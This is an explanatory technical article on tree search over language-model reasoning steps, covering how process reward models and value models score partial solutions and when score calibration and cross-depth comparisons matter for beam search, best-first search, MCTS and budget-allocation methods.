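# Comparing Value Estimates Across Depths in Tree Search for Mathematical and Code Reasoning

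## What does tree search over reasoning steps do, and what do its scores mean?

A language model normally solves a mathematics problem by writing one solution from start to finish. Tree search uses the same model to develop several unfinished solutions at once, scores each one, and devotes further computation to those that score well. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual motive, which is that a model writing a single chain of reasoning has little chance of recovering from an early error. A search can return to a point before the error and try another continuation. Classical search programs for games and planning worked on the same principle. With language models, the moves are stretches of text, too numerous to list, and a second trained model often supplies the scores.

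A program outside the model runs the tree search, calling the model repeatedly. In *Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025) contrast this with models such as Alibaba's QwQ, whose reasoning is built into their weights. Those models can also revise their reasoning, but only later in the same text. An external search chooses which text to continue by comparing scores.

### One problem, searched

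Take a small algebra problem: x + y = 10 and xy = 21; what is x² + y²? The answer is 58. The language model that proposes the next reasoning step is the *policy*. Asked four times for a first step, it might write these:

- A: expand (x + y)² = 100 into x² + 2xy + y² = 100.
- B: substitute y = 10 − x, so that x(10 − x) = 21.
- C: substitute y = 21/x, so that x + 21/x = 10.
- D: square the sum to get x² + y² = 10². (This is a mistake, because the term 2xy has gone missing.)

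A *node* is the problem together with the steps written so far, and its *depth* is the number of those steps. The bare problem is the root, at depth 0, and A to D are four nodes at depth 1. A learned model gives each node a number called the *step score*, usually between 0 and 1.

Suppose the search extends branch A and the policy writes "2xy = 42, so x² + y² = 58". This makes a *terminal node*, one that contains a final answer, at depth 2. Branch B reaches the same answer at depth 5, because the policy has to multiply out to a quadratic, factor it, read off 3 and 7, and then square and add. A *checker* tests a finished answer automatically, here by comparing it with 58, or for a program by running unit tests. On mathematics benchmarks, the search does not have access to the experimenters' answer key. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss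 and Kristiadi, 2025) points out that a good search strategy therefore depends on how far one can trust the scores.

The *frontier* is the set of nodes that the search has generated but not yet extended. If the search had extended only B, by three more steps, the frontier would hold A, C and D at depth 1 and a node at depth 4 that already contains "x and y are 3 and 7".

A node's depth depends partly on what counts as a step. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a line, a sentence and a whole passage beginning with "wait" as possible steps, and the same reasoning will have a different depth under each. In some systems, every node is a complete solution, and the search moves from one node to the next by rewriting it. Below, a node is a partial solution.

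### Where the scores come from

Ideally, a search would score each node by its *success probability*, which *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines as the chance that a particular language model, continuing from that node, ends with a correct answer. The definition specifies the model because one that rarely makes arithmetic mistakes is more likely to finish the same partial solution correctly.

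A *value model* is a model trained to predict the success probability. *Process reward model*, or PRM, is a broader term for any learned model that scores every step of a solution. Some PRMs are instead trained on human judgments of whether each step is correct, which is a different target from the success probability. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution.

*Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows a PRM's scores for two solutions to an exam question about an arithmetic sequence. The models used have 34 billion parameters, more than most in this literature. The printed scores for the solution that reaches the right answer, −18, are 0.99, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.93. In the other solution, the score drops from 0.99 to 0.53 at a step that adds six terms incorrectly, and is 0.38 when the solution reaches its wrong answer, −8. An outcome reward model scored the wrong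 solution higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.73 for the right one.

A node's true success probability is unknown, so training labels commonly come from *rollouts*, which are complete solutions that the policy writes starting from a given node. To label node B, the policy finishes the problem from B n times, the checker tests each ending, and the label is the share that pass. If five of eight rollouts reach 58, the label is 5/8, or 0.625. Shao and colleagues labelled steps this way in about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems (school word problems) and 270,000 solutions to MATH problems (competition mathematics), using a 7-billion-parameter model to write eight rollouts per step.

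The method takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution needs eighty rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a way to use fewer rollouts when the main goal is to find the first error. The search starts with rollouts from the middle step, and if none succeeds, it looks for the error in the first half.

Eight rollouts are also not many. Sun and colleagues show that the number of passing rollouts follows a binomial distribution. The recorded share is therefore right on average, and its standard error is

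$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the true success probability. For p = 0.5 and n = 8 this is about 0.18, so a node with an even chance will quite ordinarily get a label of 3/8 or 5/8. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Or compare two nodes, with true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 and eight rollouts each. The worse node comes out with the higher label about a quarter of the time, and the two tie in a further 18% of cases.

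Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, object that standard training treats this ratio as exact, although sampling again from the same node could give a different one. Their own data has sixteen rollouts per node, for a worst-case standard error of 0.125. If the labels are right on average, their errors partly cancel when a model learns from hundreds of thousands of them, so the 0.18 standard error for eight rollouts applies to a single label, not to the trained model's score. It also applies in full when someone uses eight rollouts to test whether a single score was accurate.

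*Math-Shepherd* also has a cruder *hard label*, which is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues trained their PRM on it for convenience and found no substantial difference in the result. As an estimate of success probability, the hard label is biased upwards. If each of n rollouts succeeds with probability p, a node gets a 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 57% for p = 0.1 and n = 8 and keeps rising with n. This fits their results on 160 steps they annotated by hand. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the rollouts, hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time at n = 4 but less often with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives.

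Both kinds of label measure the ability of the model that wrote the rollouts. *SCAN* (2025) points out that PRMs trained on rollouts generally estimate how likely that model is to reach the correct answer, which can differ a good deal from whether the step is correct. The algebra in node C above is correct, but a weak policy may make a mistake with the fractions. Node D is wrong, but a policy will sometimes notice the missing term and recover.

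### Order and probability

In this example, the four nodes have invented success probabilities. The third column of this table shows hypothetical PRM scores for them, and the last column shows the scores of a simpler model that returns the average for every node.

| | True success probability | Scores in perfect order | One score for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Node B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
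| Node C | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Node D | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.425 | 0 |
| Brier score, on average | 0.175 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

*Ranking quality* is how often the better of two nodes gets the higher score. The scores in the third column rank all six pairs of the four nodes correctly. *Calibration* is how closely scores match success rates. About 70% of the nodes that a model scores at 0.7 should lead to success. By that standard, every score in the third column is wrong, and D's is especially far off, at 0.80 when the true chance of success is 0.10.

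Two measures of calibration recur in the literature, and Park and colleagues use both. The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between score and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

where m is the number of nodes, s is a node's score, and y is 1 if the solution succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better, but perfect probabilities do not bring it to zero. For a node with success probability p, the expected value is (s − p)² + p(1 − p), and no scoring model can remove the second term. This is why the true probabilities in the second column of the table still get 0.175. A Brier score therefore depends on how uncertain the problems were as well as on how good the scores are, and one figure cannot show whether a bad result comes from poor ordering or from wrong probabilities. Park and colleagues replace the single outcome y with the share of rollouts that succeed,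 which shrinks the irreducible part by a factor of n. Their figures are not comparable with Brier scores that use single outcomes.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, sorts nodes into bins by score, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compares averages within each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{m_b}{m}\,\bigl|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\bigr|$$

Here m_b is the number of nodes in bin b, and the two barred terms are the nodes' average score and the share of them that succeeded. ECE is zero for perfect probabilities. As Park and colleagues warn, it is also zero for the constant scores in the last column of the table, because a constant equal to the average success rate puts every node in one bin, where the average score equals the share that succeeded. The constant scores do better than the perfectly ordered scores on both measures, but they don't rank the nodes, so a search that used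 them would choose at random.

Because ECE averages within bins, a single figure pooled over all depths can also hide errors that vary with depth. If a model gives 0.5 to a batch of shallow nodes whose true success probability is 0.3, and to an equal number of deep nodes whose true success probability is 0.7, the average prediction and the average success probability in the bin are both 0.5. The ECE is therefore zero, even though every shallow node ties with every deep node when the deep nodes are more likely to succeed.

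### Four ways to search

*Best-of-N* is a simpler alternative to tree search. The policy generates N complete solutions independently, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. Using a PRM also requires a rule for reducing each solution's step scores to one score, such as taking the last or the lowest.

*Beam search* extends a fixed number of nodes at each depth and keeps the best of the results. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a typical set-up with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. In each round, the policy generates 4, 8 or 12 continuations for each of four partial solutions, and the search keeps the four that a PRM scores highest out of the resulting 16 to 48. The search does not return to discarded branches, and Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that once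 a search has pruned every ancestor of a correct solution, no further computation will recover it.

*Best-first search* always extends the highest-scoring node on the frontier, whatever its depth. The policy writes several next steps from that node, each step joins the frontier with its own score, and the search picks again. The search can leave a branch and come back to it later.

*Monte Carlo tree search*, or MCTS, came out of computer Go and descends from the root many times over. Each descent follows promising steps to the edge of the tree, adds new nodes there, estimates their worth with a rollout or a learned score, and feeds the result into the running averages of all the nodes above. In the standard rule, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, set out, the search at node s takes the step a with the largest value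 of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where Q is the average result of that step so far, N counts visits, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours steps it has rarely tried.

Plain best-of-N and beam search do not need probabilities. Park and colleagues observe that both use only the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order doesn't change their choices. A beam of two keeps A and B whether it uses the second or third column of the table. Hariri and colleagues similarly think that, for pruning in general, the order of competing nodes on one problem often matters more than calibration. But the earlier frontier held A, C and D at depth 1 and "x and y are 3 and 7" at depth 4. The PRM orders the three shallow nodes perfectly, but that doesn't help in choosing between A, at 0.95, and a nearly finished solution that the same PRM scores at 0.90.

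## Which search decisions compare scores across depths?

Beam search normally compares nodes with the same number of steps, so it avoids choices like the one between A and the nearly finished solution. How much harm a bad scale does depends on which nodes a search compares and whether it only ranks their scores or does arithmetic with them.

One way to make this precise is to start with correct success probabilities, distort them, and check whether the search still makes the same decisions. An *increasing transformation* is a distortion under which the larger of any two numbers stays larger. Squaring and taking the square root are both examples for numbers between 0 and 1.

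| Decision | What the search compares | Distortions that change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best child of one parent | Siblings | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each parent |
| Beam search | All candidates at one depth | One increasing transformation per depth |
| Sharing a budget by softmax within one depth | Gaps between scores at one depth | Adding a constant at each depth; multiplying by a positive constant if the temperature changes to match |
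| Best-first search | The whole frontier | One increasing transformation for the whole tree |
| MCTS with averaged values | Siblings, using averages of scores from below them | One linear rescaling for the whole tree (with a positive factor), with the exploration bonus rescaled to match |
| Fixed thresholds and budget rules | Each score with a number chosen in advance | None |

The table covers systematic distortions only. Real scores also contain random errors, which can put even two siblings in the wrong order.

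An algorithm's name doesn't always show which row of the table it belongs in. In *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, Li (2025) implements best-first search by repeatedly selecting the top k nodes and treats this as equivalent to the original system's priority queue. The equivalence holds if the selection covers the whole frontier, but selecting the top k among nodes at a single depth is beam search.

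### A square root at shallow depths

Suppose the frontier holds a shallow node with a success probability of 0.55 and a deep node with 0.70. The scoring model is accurate for deep nodes, but its score for a shallow node is the square root of the true probability. The shallow node scores 0.74 and the deep node scores 0.70, so best-first search extends the shallow node even though it is less likely to succeed.

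Choices within one depth are unaffected. Beam search keeps the same nodes it would keep with the true probabilities, and the model would score perfectly on any test of how well it ranks nodes within a single depth.

The search can make this mistake even when the probabilities are far apart. A shallow node with probability p outranks a deep node with probability q whenever p is greater than q², so every shallow node above 0.49 outranks a deep node at 0.70. If ten such shallow nodes are on the frontier, the search extends all ten before it reaches the deep node. The delay may be much longer if their children also count as shallow, because those scores are inflated too. Children that count as deep have accurate scores, so they add to the delay only if they exceed 0.70.

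Taking the square root of the scores at every depth would do no harm here, because the deep node would score 0.84, ahead of 0.74. Best-first search needs one scale for the whole tree, but the scores do not have to be probabilities.

Depth-first search can also need to compare scores across depths when it backtracks. *Breaking the Reward Barrier* (2026) describes a version that follows the most promising path to its end, then returns to earlier nodes with high values. Those nodes lie at different depths, so the search has to rank them together to choose among them.

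### Sharing a budget within one depth

Some methods stay within one depth but give each node a share of the budget that grows with its score. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, introduced one called REBASE, for reward balanced search. The policy starts by writing N first steps. At each depth i, a PRM scores the nodes, and the search subtracts the number of newly finished solutions from its remaining budget B_i. Node j then gets

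$$W_j = \text{Round}\left(B_i\,\frac{\exp(R_j/T_b)}{\sum_k \exp(R_k/T_b)}\right)$$

children, where R_j is its score and the sum runs over the nodes at that depth. The fraction is a *softmax*, which turns any list of scores into shares that add up to 1. T_b is a temperature, and lowering it gives more of the budget to the top-scoring nodes.

The formula uses the gaps between scores, so a distortion that preserves their order can still change the allocation a lot. For example, the four first steps of the algebra problem have true probabilities of 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With a budget of 16 and a temperature of 0.1, these give A 14 children, B 2, and C and D none. The hypothetical PRM scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 give them 7, 4, 3 and 2.

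*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) adds a rule to REBASE. When a measure of uncertainty among siblings falls below a fixed threshold, the rule keeps only the top few siblings eligible and gives their parent a smaller budget. It doesn't change the reward scores or their order.

Particle filtering allocates the search budget by random sampling. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) keep N partial solutions, called particles. At each round, the policy extends every particle by one step and a PRM scores the results. The algorithm then samples N particles with replacement, with probabilities given by a softmax over their scores. A high-scoring particle is likely to appear several times in the next round, while a low-scoring one may disappear. They argue for sampling on the grounds that a PRM only approximates the truth, whereas beam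 search treats its scores as exact.

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, think that resampling still commits too early. On 128 problems from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, they cut solutions off at 1,000 tokens and estimated each one's success probability by sampling. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) generally scored these partial solutions above the estimates. Resampling goes wrong when early scores are too far apart, not when all are inflated equally, because a constant added to every score cancels out in the softmax. Giannone and colleagues argue that early scores should be fairly similar because the first steps reveal little about the outcome.

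The remedy raises the temperature when a few particles hold most of the weight, which changes each particle's odds of being drawn but not their ranking. On 128 MATH500 problems, accuracy rose from 60% to 66% (eight problems) with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and by only one problem with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The new method also makes its random draws differently, so even the larger gain may not come entirely from the temperature.

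### Cross-depth comparisons inside beam search

In the algebra problem, branch A finishes at depth 2, when branch B still has three steps to go. If the search keeps A's solution in the beam, it compares A's depth-2 score with B's score at depth 3, then at depths 4 and 5. This is a comparison across depths, even though the search extends all unfinished solutions at the same rate.

REBASE avoids comparing finished solutions with unfinished ones by removing solutions as they finish and reducing the budget accordingly. The particle filter that Puri and colleagues describe appears to make this comparison. As written, the algorithm keeps scoring and resampling all N particles until every one has stopped, so each resampling step compares the scores of finished and unfinished solutions.

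A search that sets finished solutions aside must still pick one as its answer. If it picks the one with the highest last-step score, it compares solution A's score at depth 2 with solution B's at depth 5. Best-of-N also compares scores across depths when its solutions have different lengths, even though it doesn't grow a tree.

Equal depth also doesn't guarantee equal progress. Puri and colleagues end a step wherever the policy writes a particular delimiter, so one solution may do in a single step what another does in three. If a PRM's distortion depends on how much work remains rather than on how many steps the policy has written, two nodes at the same depth can have different distortions, and beam search can misrank them. Cutting solutions at a fixed number of tokens, as Giannone and colleagues did for their measurement, equalizes their length but not necessarily their progress.

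Scores from other depths can also affect a ranking through the rule that reduces a partial solution's step scores to one number. Puri and colleagues list the last score, the lowest score and the product of all scores as common choices. The last score involves only the current depth, but the lowest may come from any depth and the product uses them all. For example, if one partial solution has step scores of 0.6 and 0.9 and another has 0.8 and 0.7, the second has the higher minimum, 0.7 against 0.6. Replacing the depth-1 scores with their square roots, 0.77 and 0.89, keeps their order but gives the first solution the higher minimum, 0.77 against 0.70. The product reverses as well, from 0.54 against 0.56 to 0.70 against 0.63. The beam search row of the table therefore assumes that the search ranks nodes by the last score.

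### Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS might look safe, since each selection is a choice among siblings. Many versions make that choice with a rule called PUCT, which takes the step a from node s with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{P(s,a)\,\sqrt{N(s)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Q and c have the same roles as in the previous section's selection rule, and N still counts visits, with N(s) as the total over all the steps from s. The main addition is P, the policy's prior probability for the step, which draws the search towards steps to which the policy gives a high probability (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For language models, *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) samples a fixed number of candidate steps and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

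Everything in the formula concerns the children of s, but the values in Q come from further down the tree. In the version that Ugadiarov and colleagues describe, each descent ends at a leaf, a node that the search has not yet extended. The leaf's value v is the value model's estimate or, for a terminal node, the reward for the answer. The program then goes back up the path and updates the running average at every step along it:

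$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{N(s,a)\,Q(s,a) + v}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Each visit count then goes up by one. The same v enters every average on the path, whatever the depth of the leaf.

Suppose A and B have equal visit counts and equal priors, so their exploration bonuses are also equal. The descents through A ended at shallow leaves with a success probability of 0.55, and the descents through B ended at deep leaves with 0.70. With the square-root distortion, A's average is 0.74 and B's is 0.70, so the search descends into A. This is the same error as in best-first search, even though A and B are siblings.

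Averaging also makes MCTS more sensitive than best-first search to distorted scores. If every score is the square of the true probability, whatever the depth, best-first search still ranks nodes correctly, but MCTS can misrank branches. For example, if one branch has two leaves at 0.5 and another has leaves at 0.9 and 0.05, the true averages are 0.50 and 0.475, but the squares average 0.25 and 0.41, which reverses the order. Only a linear rescaling, which multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds the same constant, is guaranteed to preserve the order of averages.

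Some systems pass the maximum score up the tree instead of the average. According to Wei and colleagues' survey of tree search, this is typical for code that unit tests can check, while averages or sums are typical for mathematics. Any increasing transformation of the scores preserves the order of the maxima, but the search still adds an exploration bonus to each one, so the scale of the scores can still affect which node it selects.

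The size of that bonus does not depend on the values. Suppose the four first steps have equal priors, c is 1.25, and the search has made 16 visits, nine of them to A and one to D. The bonus is then 0.125 for A and 0.625 for D. If the values are the true probabilities, value plus bonus is 0.925 for A and 0.725 for D, so the search visits A next. With the hypothetical PRM scores, the sums are 1.075 for A and 1.425 for D, so the search next visits D, which fails nine times out of ten.

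If the designer knows the range of the values, adjusting the constant solves this problem. The game program in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) starts from a constant of 2.5, scaled up to suit a larger range of values. MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and Atari games without knowing their rules, could not rely on a known range, because Atari scores can be arbitrarily large. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) solves this with min-max normalisation, which uses the smallest and largest values seen anywhere in the tree so far:

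$$\overline{Q}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min_{\text{tree}} Q}{\max_{\text{tree}} Q - \min_{\text{tree}} Q}$$

Any linear rescaling common to the whole tree cancels out of this formula. The formula also helps with the compressed PRM scores. If the tree contains only the four first steps, their scores become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, close to the 1, 0.71, 0.29 and 0 that the true probabilities would give.

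Normalisation doesn't correct a distortion that varies with depth. If the values in the tree run from 0.50 to 0.80, the 0.74 and 0.70 of the square-root example become 0.80 and 0.67. Their order is still wrong, and the gap is now more than three times as large relative to the exploration bonus. Normalisation can also have no effect when terminal rewards are 0 or 1. Once the search has visited a failed answer and a successful one, the minimum and maximum are 0 and 1, so the formula leaves every value unchanged, however narrow the range of the value model's own estimates.

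A search that replaces PUCT can still depend on the scale of the values. Ugadiarov and colleagues propose a search that ranks candidate steps at the root by the sum of random noise, the logarithm of the policy's probability, and the value multiplied by at least 50. With a multiplier of 50, a difference of 0.04 in value affects the ranking as much as a factor of about 7 in the policy's probability. Halving every value would reduce that factor to about 2.7.

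### Thresholds and budget rules

A threshold compares a score with a number chosen in advance. Consider a search that is meant to abandon every node with less than a 20% chance of success. If the model outputs the square root of the success probability at all depths, the cutoff should be about 0.45 rather than 0.2. Finding the right cutoff requires measuring calibration, which is how scores relate to success rates.

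Budget rules can go further and calculate with the probability. Suppose a search wants a 95% chance of at least one success from a node, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. It needs the smallest n for which

$$1-(1-p)^n \ge 0.95$$

For p = 0.2, this is 14 attempts. If the model output the square root, 0.45, the search would make only 6 attempts, and the true chance of at least one success would be 74%.

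### Does best-first search need an absolute scale?

The square-root example might suggest that best-first search needs true probabilities. A result from classical planning shows that it can manage with less. Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, study problems with known moves and costs, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a maze. Their search always expands the frontier state with the lowest value of

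$$f(s) = \alpha\, g(s) + \beta\, h(s)$$

where g is the cost of reaching the state and h, the heuristic, is a learned number meant to guide the search to the goal. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives greedy best-first search, which is best-first search as described here, except that low numbers are good. Setting both to 1 gives A*, a classical algorithm that also takes into account the cost already incurred.

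Their theorem concerns searches that expand only states on the optimal path they return. A search does this if and only if the one frontier state on that path always has a strictly lower f than every other frontier state, because the search always expands the state with the lowest f. The theorem does not require h to be the true remaining cost.

The search does have to compare some states across depths. In the paper's example, the optimal path runs from the start through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. The start also leads to two states off this path, s₄ and s₅, and s₁ leads to two more, s₆ and s₇. Once the search has expanded s₁, s₂ must have a lower f than all four of these states. s₆ and s₇ are its siblings, but s₄ and s₅ are still on the frontier at depth 1. A heuristic that ranked states perfectly within each depth could therefore still fail by giving s₄ or s₅ a lower f than s₂.

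In another respect, the requirement is weaker than a complete ranking. States on the correct path don't need to be ranked against each other, because only one of them is on the frontier at a time. Neither do the wrong turns.

Best-first search can compare states across depths using only the order of their scores, not an absolute scale, but only when it ranks by the learned score alone. Chrestien and colleagues describe the solutions to their ranking objective as invariant under strictly monotone transformations. This is true of greedy best-first search when the transformation is increasing, but not of A*, which adds the estimated remaining cost h to the cost so far g. If one state has g = 1 and h = 6 and another has g = 5 and h = 3, A* prefers the first, with a total of 7 against 8. Doubling h changes the totals to 13 and 11, so A* prefers the second. A reasoning search that adds a length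 penalty to its step scores depends on their scale for the same reason.

Chrestien and colleagues tested the idea on eight planning domains, using neural networks trained for planning, not language models. They compared networks trained to rank states with networks trained to predict the remaining cost. In greedy best-first search, the networks trained with the matching ranking objective solved more problems in 12 of 16 test settings and tied in the other four. On Sokoban with six boxes, they solved 71% of problems, compared with 51% for the cost predictors. The comparison somewhat favours ranking, because only the ranking networks were also trained on states just off the solution path.

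Another of their objectives used only states on the solution path and trained h to decrease from each state to the next. Search with the resulting heuristic solved 56% of the six-box problems. For a PRM, the equivalent would be training scores to rise along correct solutions without comparing them with incorrect steps. The scale mattered again when they used a network in a search it wasn't trained for. On the largest mazes, A* solved 49% of problems with a heuristic trained for A*, but only 37% with one trained for greedy best-first search.

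The theorem applies only partly to language models. A planner can generate every successor of a state, whereas a policy samples a few next steps and may miss every step that leads to the answer. In that case, no state on the frontier satisfies the theorem's condition. The theorem also covers only perfect heuristics and doesn't quantify how much worse the search performs with an imperfect one. Chrestien and colleagues leave open whether a perfect heuristic exists for a given problem, but note that computing one is as hard as solving the problem.

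Even exact scores can rank partial routes in the wrong order. Suppose one route to the goal has steps of length 8 and 3, and another has steps of length 2, 4 and 4. After the first step, the exact remaining distances are 3 and 8. Greedy best-first search follows the route with the smaller remaining distance and returns a path of length 11, although the other route has length 10.

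## What does a step score estimate, and does it drift with depth?

Best-first search compares nodes at different depths, so it needs scores that mean the same thing throughout the tree. Whether step scores meet this requirement depends on what the model was trained to predict, and models called "PRMs" or "value models" are trained to predict quite different quantities. Some of these quantities rise or fall as a solution gets longer, even when every score is exactly right.

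*Drift* here means the average change in score when the policy adds one more step:

$$d(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{score}(s') \mid s\bigr] - \text{score}(s)$$

where s is a node and s′ is the node after the policy's next step. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) cites the theorem behind this definition, the Doob decomposition, by which any sequence of scores with finite averages splits in exactly one way into a predictable trend and fluctuations that average zero. The drift is one step of the trend.

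The table gives the exact score for each target at each depth of branch B, a correct five-step solution to the algebra problem. The success probabilities are invented, and the product row assumes that every step scores 0.95.

| Target | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 | None |
| A correct continuation exists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Level or down |
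| Every step so far is correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Level or down |
| Product of step scores | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | Level or down |
| Progress towards the answer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | Up along correct solutions |
| Advantage of the latest step | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.05 | Averages zero at every depth |
| Preference among siblings | – | – | – | – | – | Training data do not fix it |

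### Success probability

To reach a correct answer from node s, the policy has to write some next step a and then succeed from the node that follows. Let V(s) be the success probability and π(a | s) the chance that the policy writes a. Adding up over all possible steps gives

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V(s + a)$$

The right-hand side is the average success probability of the next node, so the drift is zero. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*, a mathematical model of a fair game. *BRIAR* (2026) states the result for reasoning trees, where the sequence stays between 0 and 1 and ends at the checker's verdict. The result would also hold for partial scores, such as the share of unit tests a program passes, because *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves that the value of an unfinished answer is its expected final reward whenever the whole reward comes at the end.

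Suppose the policy writes A, B, C and D equally often in the algebra problem. Their success probabilities are 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the root's success probability is the average, 0.45.

*TPPO* (2026) derives how far each token moves the score. Each token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of how often it appears at that point in successful solutions to how often it appears there in failed ones. The same holds for whole steps. Successful solutions start with step A 44% of the time and failed ones 9% of the time, a ratio of 4.9. This raises the odds from 0.82 to 4, so the score rises from 0.45 to 0.80.

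The drift is zero when averaged over everything the policy might write next, but not once someone selects among the results. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026), which proves the same theorem for diffusion language models, points out that scores along individual paths fluctuate and that successful paths end at 1. After the first step of the algebra problem, the average score is 0.61 among solutions that go on to succeed and 0.32 among those that fail. A plot of exact scores along correct solutions will therefore slope upwards. Search also selects among results, so if it keeps only A, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.80 in one step.

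Leaving out finished solutions can also make scores appear to drift with depth. If the policy always solves one problem in two steps and solves another 30% of the time in ten steps, the average success probability over both is 0.65 at depth 1. At depth 5 only the harder problem is left, so the average is 0.30, although neither problem's scores have drifted.

The spread of scores does change with depth. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a robotics paper that uses the same mathematics, shows that from a node with success probability p, the squared changes in score over all remaining steps add up to p(1 − p) on average, however many steps there are. The total from the root of the algebra problem is 0.2475, and the first step accounts for 0.0725 of it. Sampled solutions all start with the same score at the root and end at 0 or 1, so exact scores tend to be more extreme for deep nodes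 than for shallow ones.

All of this holds only if the score estimates the success of the same policy that writes the steps. Suppose a second model succeeds from each of the four nodes as often as the policy does, but starts with A 70% of the time and with each of the others 10% of the time. Its success probability at the root is 0.66. If a value model were trained on the second model's rollouts, scores in a search with the original policy would fall from 0.66 at the root to an average of 0.45 after the first step, even though every score would be correct for the second model. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* also defines the success probability in terms of the remaining budget. Rollouts that start with a full token budget will overstate a deep node's chance of success in a search that has nearly run out of tokens.

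### Whether a correct continuation exists

A weaker target is 1 if at least one continuation of the node reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If a child has a correct continuation, so does its parent, so the target can drop from 1 to 0 along a solution but can never return to 1.

Taken literally, this is nearly useless for a language model, which gives some small probability to almost any text, including "wait, I dropped a term", so even node D has a correct continuation. The usual substitute is the hard label, which is 1 if any of n rollouts succeeds. *Math-Shepherd* used it in 2023 with n = 8.

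A model that learned these labels perfectly would output 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. On average, this score drifts downwards with depth because the curve flattens as p grows, so a gain in p raises the score less than an equal loss lowers it. Suppose a node with a success probability of 0.10 leads equally often to nodes at 0.20 and at 0. With n = 8, the parent scores 0.57, and its children score 0.83 and 0, which average 0.42.

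In principle, this drift doesn't harm best-first search, because the formula is the same increasing function of success probability at every depth. Drift alone therefore doesn't show that comparisons across depths will fail. A greater concern is that the formula compresses differences between success probabilities. It turns 0.60 and 0.90 into 0.9993 and 0.99999999, which a trained model is unlikely to distinguish reliably.

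### Whether every step so far is correct

Human annotators usually judge the steps themselves. The target is then 1 until the first error and 0 from that step on, so it too can only stay the same or fall.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and trained PRMs from GPT-4, a much larger model than most in this literature. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (correct but making no progress), and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The main results count neutral steps as positive.

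An exact score of this kind doesn't distinguish a promising node from a stalled one. Node A and the nearly finished "x and y are 3 and 7" both score 1, and so would a node that restated the problem ten times. Lightman and colleagues ran into this problem in an early phase of data collection. Annotators chose among alternative next steps, and the solution continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. They describe solutions that got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps.

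A model that is unsure about each step will produce scores that decline gradually. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that if the error rate per step is constant, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. At a 5% error rate, the chance that a solution is still error-free is 0.95 after one step and 0.60 after ten.

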